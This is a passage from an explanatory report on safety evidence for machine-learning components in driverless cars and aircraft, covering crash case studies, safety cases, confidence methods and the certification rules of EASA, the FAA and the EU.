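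The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Several earlier steps could have caught the software faults. A hazard analysis should have included people crossing in the middle of a block. Checking recordings against a formal requirement that an object keep its history when its label changes would have revealed a violation in the first recording with an unstable label. In a closed-loop simulation, a search that varied where a pedestrian crossed would probably have produced this collision quickly. Testing the detector on single images could have missed the problem, because the car did detect something in time and the fault was in how the software linked detections over time.

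### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had stopped tracking the pedestrian accurately after the first collision and wrongly inferred that something had hit the side of the car. The software was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a minor side collision. One of the car's cameras had her legs in view, but the software did not identify them as part of a person under the car.

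The fallback was therefore the hazard. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision but dangerous when someone is under the car, and the software distinguished these cases using the same perception that had just failed. A hazard analysis of the fallback could have considered what would happen if the software misidentified the kind of collision. Engineers could then have tested this on a track with a dummy under the car, or in simulation by feeding the software false collision reports. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would stay where they were after such a collision.

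The case also shows how much investigators depend on the company. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had not clearly told officials about the dragging. Cruise instead relied on showing them the full video, but a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted it. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the federal regulator later reached a settlement with Cruise over its incomplete reports. Without the video, the public record might have described only a car that stopped after another driver caused a crash.

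### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. The Austin school district's bus cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since August.

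Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December for 3,067 vehicles. A recall of a driverless fleet is usually a software update, so the cars did not have to go to a garage. The district reported more illegal passes after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they added nothing to Waymo's injury figures. In Austin, Waymo's rate of injury crashes up to June 2026 was 84 percent below the human benchmark, and it had no serious-injury crashes there. A fleet can have a low injury rate and still break this rule, because a car rarely meets a stopped school bus and a child is seldom crossing at that moment. Years could pass before a crash revealed the problem, though the consequences of that crash could be terrible.

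Engineers could have found the defect much earlier with a designed test. Traffic law already defines the required behavior, and they could vary the bus's position, its lights, its stop arm and the number of lanes. After a fix, 300 independent encounters with stopped buses without a violation would support a claim that the cars fail less than 1 percent of the time. Engineers could run this test on a track or in a city with many buses. Waiting for the average injury rate to change would be a poor way to check the repair.

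The same caution applies to the average for pedestrians. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues note another NTSB investigation from 2026, into a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash doesn't contradict the average, but investigators may learn whether the car drives too fast past places where a child could run out.

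### What US crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver assistance if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, operators of driverless cars had to report any physical contact, even a scraped underside. From June 2025, an amended order set damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers' reports to the police. The change should remove many trivial cases, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean a fall in crashes.

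The reports' most serious omission is mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues could calculate one only for Waymo. The reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. They don't clearly distinguish remote workers who steer the car from those who only advise it, or state who was in control at impact.

The data also need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash. They excluded about a quarter of these incidents, mostly because the crash was not on a public road, the automation was off or the event was not a crash. Nearly all the descriptions had parts removed, and some companies had removed the whole text. Waymo notes that the federal form dropped postal codes in June 2025 and restored them that September.

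Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, and NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash. They also want standard codes for damage and injuries, since reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. These changes would make crash rates much easier to compare, but they would not have revealed the school bus problem, because a car that passes a bus without touching anyone has no crash to report. To find such cases, regulators would also need reports of serious traffic violations.

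### Disengagement counts

For years, California also required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, times when the software gave up control or the test driver took over for safety. Miles per disengagement is a poor measure of safety, though news stories often used it to rank companies.

Suppose two companies test the same software on the same roads. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so ten times in 10,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over only once in the same distance. The second company's disengagement rate is ten times lower, although its test drives are probably more dangerous. A company can also lower its rate by choosing easier streets. The rate counts a takeover prompted by a confusing traffic cone the same as one that prevents a death, and it misses any danger the driver doesn't notice. In Tempe, the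 operator took the wheel about 0.02 seconds before impact, so that crash would have added one disengagement to the total. The measure can't be applied to driverless cars, which have no test driver to take over.

Disengagement data are more useful when engineers estimate what would have happened without the disengagement. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) does this for 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all driven with a trained operator. Waymo simulated each disengagement to see whether the car would have collided with something if the operator had not acted. It reported 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. These results depend on how the simulator expects other road users to react, but they are far more informative about the software than a count of disengagements.

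## Combining the evidence in safety cases and certification

A car maker may have test results, proofs and crash records for its pedestrian brake and still not know whether to sell it. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them. It has four parts:

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most one person in 1,000".
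- Evidence is a result that bears on the claim, such as a test log.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it.

Engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Suppose the broad claim is that the brake is acceptably safe for upright pedestrians on dry country roads in daylight, at up to 70 km/h. The table shows a short safety case for this claim, with invented results.

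| Kind of evidence | Claim | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | The detector reports 99.9% of people at least 50 metres away | 3,000 approaches, no late report | The approaches are independent and resemble real ones |
| Proof about the network | Faint camera noise rarely hides a person | Proofs for 960 of 1,000 sample images | Real noise is no stronger than in the proofs |
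| Proof about the closed loop | The car stops in time after a report at 50 metres | Proof for all speeds up to 70 km/h | The brakes slow the car by 5 m/s² |
| Runtime monitoring | The driver gets a warning in unfamiliar scenes | 300 unfamiliar scenes, all flagged | Later surprises resemble those scenes |
| Falsification | No ordinary way of crossing the road defeats the brake | 100,000 simulated runs, no collision | The simulator behaves like the road |
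| Designed experiment | Dark coats make little difference in daylight | 600 approaches in each coat, no misses | No untested condition changes the effect |
| Shared testbed | The result doesn't depend on the maker's own track | An outside team's 300 approaches, no misses | Dummies look like people to the camera |
| Crash and service records | The car rarely brakes for nothing | 300,000 hours with the last version, no ghost braking | The new version behaves like the last one |

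The safety case rests mainly on the statistical test and the closed-loop proof. If the detector reports at least 99.9 percent of people in time and the car then always stops, the brake fails for at most one person in 1,000. The 3,000 approaches support the 99.9 percent figure with 95 percent confidence. Most of the other results come from checking whether those approaches left out conditions in which the detector does worse.

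The case against ghost braking is much weaker because it relies on one result from an older network. The table also doesn't show that missing one person in 1,000 is tolerable. The car maker has to argue for that separately, for instance by comparing the brake with an unassisted driver.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

Researchers at the University of York published a method in 2021 for building a case like this about a learned component. They call it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each with its own evidence and a template for the argument:

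1. State what the whole system's safety requires of the component.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements for accuracy and robustness.
3. Specify the data, collect them and check them.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

Borg and colleagues followed these stages for SMIRK and produced the 34 items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes. The method makes omissions easier to spot, since a reviewer can see at once if the data requirements are missing. But it starts from existing safety requirements for the whole system and sets no accuracy targets, so the SMIRK team chose the limit of 7 percent missed pedestrians themselves.

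UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, covers a whole autonomous product instead of one component. The National Academies committee calls it a good example of a tool for developing safety cases in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. The standard is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would suit a driverless taxi better than a brake that assists a driver. It lists the topics a safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark.

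Its most useful idea may be the safety performance indicator, a measurement taken during use to check whether a claim still holds. For the pedestrian brake, each car could record its deceleration in every hard stop. If deceleration was below 5 m/s² in more than an agreed share of these stops, the main assumption of the closed-loop proof would no longer hold, and the car maker could find out before anyone was hit.

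### When two results conflict

Suppose the closed-loop proof is correct, but on a test road with loose gravel the car hits the dummy at 42 km/h. The engineers should compare the log with each assumption in the proof. If the detector reported the dummy at 50 metres but the car decelerated at only 3 m/s², less than the proof assumed, the proof did not cover this run. They can repeat the proof with the lower deceleration, but they would then have to either limit the speed on gravel to about 57 km/h or require the detector to report people 73 metres away. They could also exclude gravel roads from the operational design domain, if the car can recognise them.

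If every assumption held and the car still hit the dummy, the equations for the car, the proof tool or the car's software must be wrong. The engineers can't rely on the proof until they know which.

A simulator and a track can also give different failure rates. Suppose a million simulated approaches contain 1,000 misses, or 0.1 percent, while 200 approaches on the track contain four, or 2 percent. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, four or more misses in 200 would occur by chance only about 6 times in 100,000. But the two tests may have covered different conditions. If the track team concentrated on low sun and dark coats, and the simulator also gives about 2 percent for those conditions, the results are consistent, and the engineers need only weight each condition by how often it occurs on the road.

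If conditions on the track and in the simulator were the same, the simulator is too optimistic. Combining the results would hide this, because the million simulated runs would keep the overall rate at 0.1 percent. The engineers should base the claim on the track results, which give a 95 percent upper bound of about 4.5 percent, and repeat the 200 approaches one by one in the simulator to find where the results differ. Until they fix the simulator, they can still use it to help choose what to try on the track.

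A system can perform well on average in service and still fail in one scenario, as Waymo's cars did when they passed stopped school buses. If the safety case depends on both "the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers" and "the cars stop for school buses", strong evidence for the first claim can't make up for a failure of the second, or the reverse. Deciding what to do with the fleet until the fault is fixed is harder. Grounding every car could increase injuries if human drivers replaced them. Keeping the cars away from school routes at the start and end of the school day would disrupt little of the service and remove most of the danger, and the company could lift the restriction once a designed test had provided evidence that the repair worked.

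### Evidence that shares a weakness

Several results that agree are convincing only if they could have been wrong for different reasons. Suppose engineers initially consider a brake equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe brake always passes their tests, and an unsafe one passes any single test 10 percent of the time. After the brake passes one test, the probability that it is unsafe is 9.1 percent. After it passes two independent tests, the probability is 1.0 percent.

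Now suppose both tests run in the same simulator, and there is a 5 percent chance that an error in the simulator, such as coats that are too bright, lets an unsafe brake pass every simulated test. Each test on its own still passes an unsafe brake 10 percent of the time. But after two passes, the probability that the brake is unsafe is 5.0 percent, five times as high as in the previous example. Further tests in that simulator cannot bring it below 4.8 percent, so one modest test on a real track would lower it more than they could.

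Shared data cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. People label training images by drawing a box around each object, and the National Academies committee warns that a missing or misplaced box can damage the network's performance. If the same people label the test images and tend to leave out pedestrians half hidden by a hedge, the network learns to ignore such pedestrians and the test counts this as correct. A novelty detector trained on those images may also fail to flag them. A track test doesn't depend on the labels, because the engineers put the dummy behind the hedge themselves and know it is there.

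Many sources are only partly independent. The insurance institute's study of Waymo, for example, relied on the company's mileage figures. For each pair of results that support the same claim, a safety case should therefore list what could make both wrong. If the two results share a simulator, a set of labels or a model of the brakes, the assessor should treat the shared part as a single piece of evidence.

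### Putting a number on confidence

Many researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. In most of them, experts assign a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these into a single number for the main claim. Some methods use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one claim depends on others. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows some belief to be assigned to neither the claim nor its negation.

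Peter Bishop and colleagues derived a simple result in 2011 that shows why doubt about the argument matters. Suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − x that the brake's failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, the brake always fails if the assessor is wrong, so the probability that it fails on the next approach is

x + (1 − x) × y

If the assessor is 95 percent sure that the brake fails at most once in 1,000 approaches, the overall probability of failure on an approach could be as high as 5.1 percent, nearly all of it from the 5 percent chance that the assessor is wrong. To guarantee an overall probability of at most one in 1,000, the assessor could aim for a brake that fails at most once in 10,000 approaches, but would have to be 99.91 percent sure that it does.

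That worst case is too pessimistic for a brake that has passed thousands of tests. If the assessor can rule out any failure rate above 1 percent, the figure falls from 5.1 to 0.15 percent. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how often the brake might fail if the argument is wrong, and safety cases often leave out that estimate.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and were unconvinced. They found that researchers usually supported a method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past systems. They also constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. Averaging can produce such answers. If nine items have 99 percent confidence and a tenth has 10 percent, the average is about 90 percent. But if the conclusion depends on the tenth item, such as the claim that the brakes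 work, nobody should be more than 10 percent confident in the conclusion.

This criticism applies to some numbers more than others. A bound on the miss rate from 3,000 approaches has a definite meaning, and other people can repeat the test. An expert's 90 percent confidence that the hazard list is complete is much harder to check. Combining the two gives a number that is only as reliable as the expert's judgment, though it looks as reliable as the test result. Such calculations are still useful for finding which assumption matters most, since an assessor can change each input and see how much the result changes.

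### Arguments written to confirm

Another criticism is that the people who write safety cases may assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the writers of the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the dangerous combination of fuel and hot air ducts that probably caused the fire.

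Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this is a general risk, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some. She recommends setting out to show that the system is unsafe. One accident can't show that safety cases do worse than other methods, but this bias is plausible, especially when the writer's employer wants to sell the product.

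A partial remedy is to record doubts in the safety case. If the case claims that no ordinary way of crossing the road defeats the brake, a reviewer might add that the search never included a child running. The claim stands only once the team has answered the doubt with new evidence or narrowed the claim. This works best if the reviewer doesn't depend on the developers for approval or pay, and has time to run a few tests.

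### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation authorities approve equipment before it flies, so they must decide in advance what evidence to require. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the approaches of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is writing general standards first, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is learning from individual projects.

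Test coverage is one example of why existing certification rules don't fit neural networks. Certifiers of conventional software check that the tests have exercised every part of the program. A neural network uses every neuron on every input, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage while providing almost no evidence of safety.

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process and showing that the result meets its requirements. It adds a second V, for data and training, to the V-model, which gives a W. Roughly, the steps are:

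1. Engineers define the component's operational design domain, with ranges and distributions for its inputs.
2. They collect data and check that these are complete, accurate and correctly labelled for that domain.
3. They train the network, test it on independent data and state a bound on how well it generalises to new inputs.
4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
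5. They install it and check the whole system against the original requirements.

The fourth step covers rounding differences between computers, which proofs about networks often leave out. If the developer later changes the computer, the approval doesn't carry over automatically. The bound in the third step is harder to provide, and for a large network most developers would probably need a large, fresh test set. EASA funded a research project on this problem and on measuring whether data are representative. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the researchers assessed several methods on aviation examples.

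EASA leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, points out that EASA requires an operational design domain for the component but doesn't explain how to define one. It proposes tables for doing so and applies them to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress stored data. The resulting definition was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, but the preprint covers only some of EASA's objectives.

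Aviation engineers give each item a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will also at first accept no learned items at levels A or B, and at the other levels it will accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples. A developer can't claim a lower level for a network merely because it is a small part of a larger system. This seems to weaken one reason for surrounding a network with a monitor and a fallback, which is to make the network itself less critical.

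### The state of the European rules

EASA has so far worked without a dedicated regulation. Its special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires in a single sentence that applicants show they meet every applicable objective in the agency's concept paper, a long guidance document.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them under human oversight (Level 2). AVweb reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

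EASA published proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules or logic) and Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). The guidance is still a draft, so a company can use it to plan, but the wording may change. EASA (2026) also told Asia-Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. That question matters for Level 3 because a person may have to take over after a long time with nothing to do.

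Industry is writing a more detailed standard through a joint committee that SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed in 2019. They will publish it as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides from that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Until then, the developer of a controller like those that flew the X-62A has draft guidance from EASA but no industry standard to follow.

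### Whether any learned function has been certified

In October 2025 AOPA, a pilots' association, reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. The leading candidate was PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft. AIN (2025) reports that the FAA and EASA were jointly reviewing it at level C, the highest level EASA will currently consider for a learned item. Daedalean had earlier worked with EASA on the research behind the W-shaped process, so the first serious applicant helped design the process used to assess it. Daedalean's involvement probably made the process more practical, but a later applicant with a different kind of network will be a better check of whether the process works generally.

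CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that an EASA manager said an AI traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that this happened.

EASA's July 2026 approval of a runway alerting system for Embraer's E2 airliners is not evidence that a learned function has passed certification. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected such systems to be among the first AI applications, but AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) refers only to "predictive algorithms", which need not involve machine learning.

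The clearest regulatory agreement concerns a much less critical function. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company deliberately chose a level D function, so that it and the FAA could study the new kinds of evidence without much risk. Collins submitted:

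- the network's design, intended use and operating conditions
- the training data, how the company collected them, and the training procedure
- test results for accuracy and reliability

The FAA approved a document that sets out how such evidence could satisfy its rules. That approval covers a method of showing compliance and does not certify the finished function. The case also transfers poorly to the pedestrian brake, because a pilot can ignore a bad altitude recommendation, but a driver may have no time to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

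### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

The closest equivalent for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see well enough in low sun. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data, verify and validate the result, monitor it in service, and assemble an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no general error rate. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a step short of a full international standard, and car makers follow it voluntarily unless a regulator or customer requires it.

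The EU AI Act is binding, but it affects cars and aircraft indirectly. It entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Aircraft and car makers follow the deadlines in their own sector's rules, so neither date applies to them directly. Article 108 of the Act changes the EU's aviation law so that future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal for this reason, but the aviation rules are still unfinished. The Act treats road vehicles in a similar way.

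The table compares what each regime asks for. AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary.

| Regime | Evidence it requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | 34 items, from requirements to deployment | Accuracy targets and the hazard analysis of the whole system |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole vehicle, an independent assessment and measurements in service | Test methods and the amount of testing |
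| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data checks, tests, monitoring and a safety argument | Acceptable error rates and most methods |
| EASA | Data checks, independent tests, a generalisation bound and checks of the version on board | Tools and methods for meeting each objective |
| FAA, in the Collins case | Design, operating conditions, training record and test results | Proposing how this evidence satisfies the existing rules |
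| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data governance, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Which level of accuracy is appropriate, unless standards or sector rules set one |
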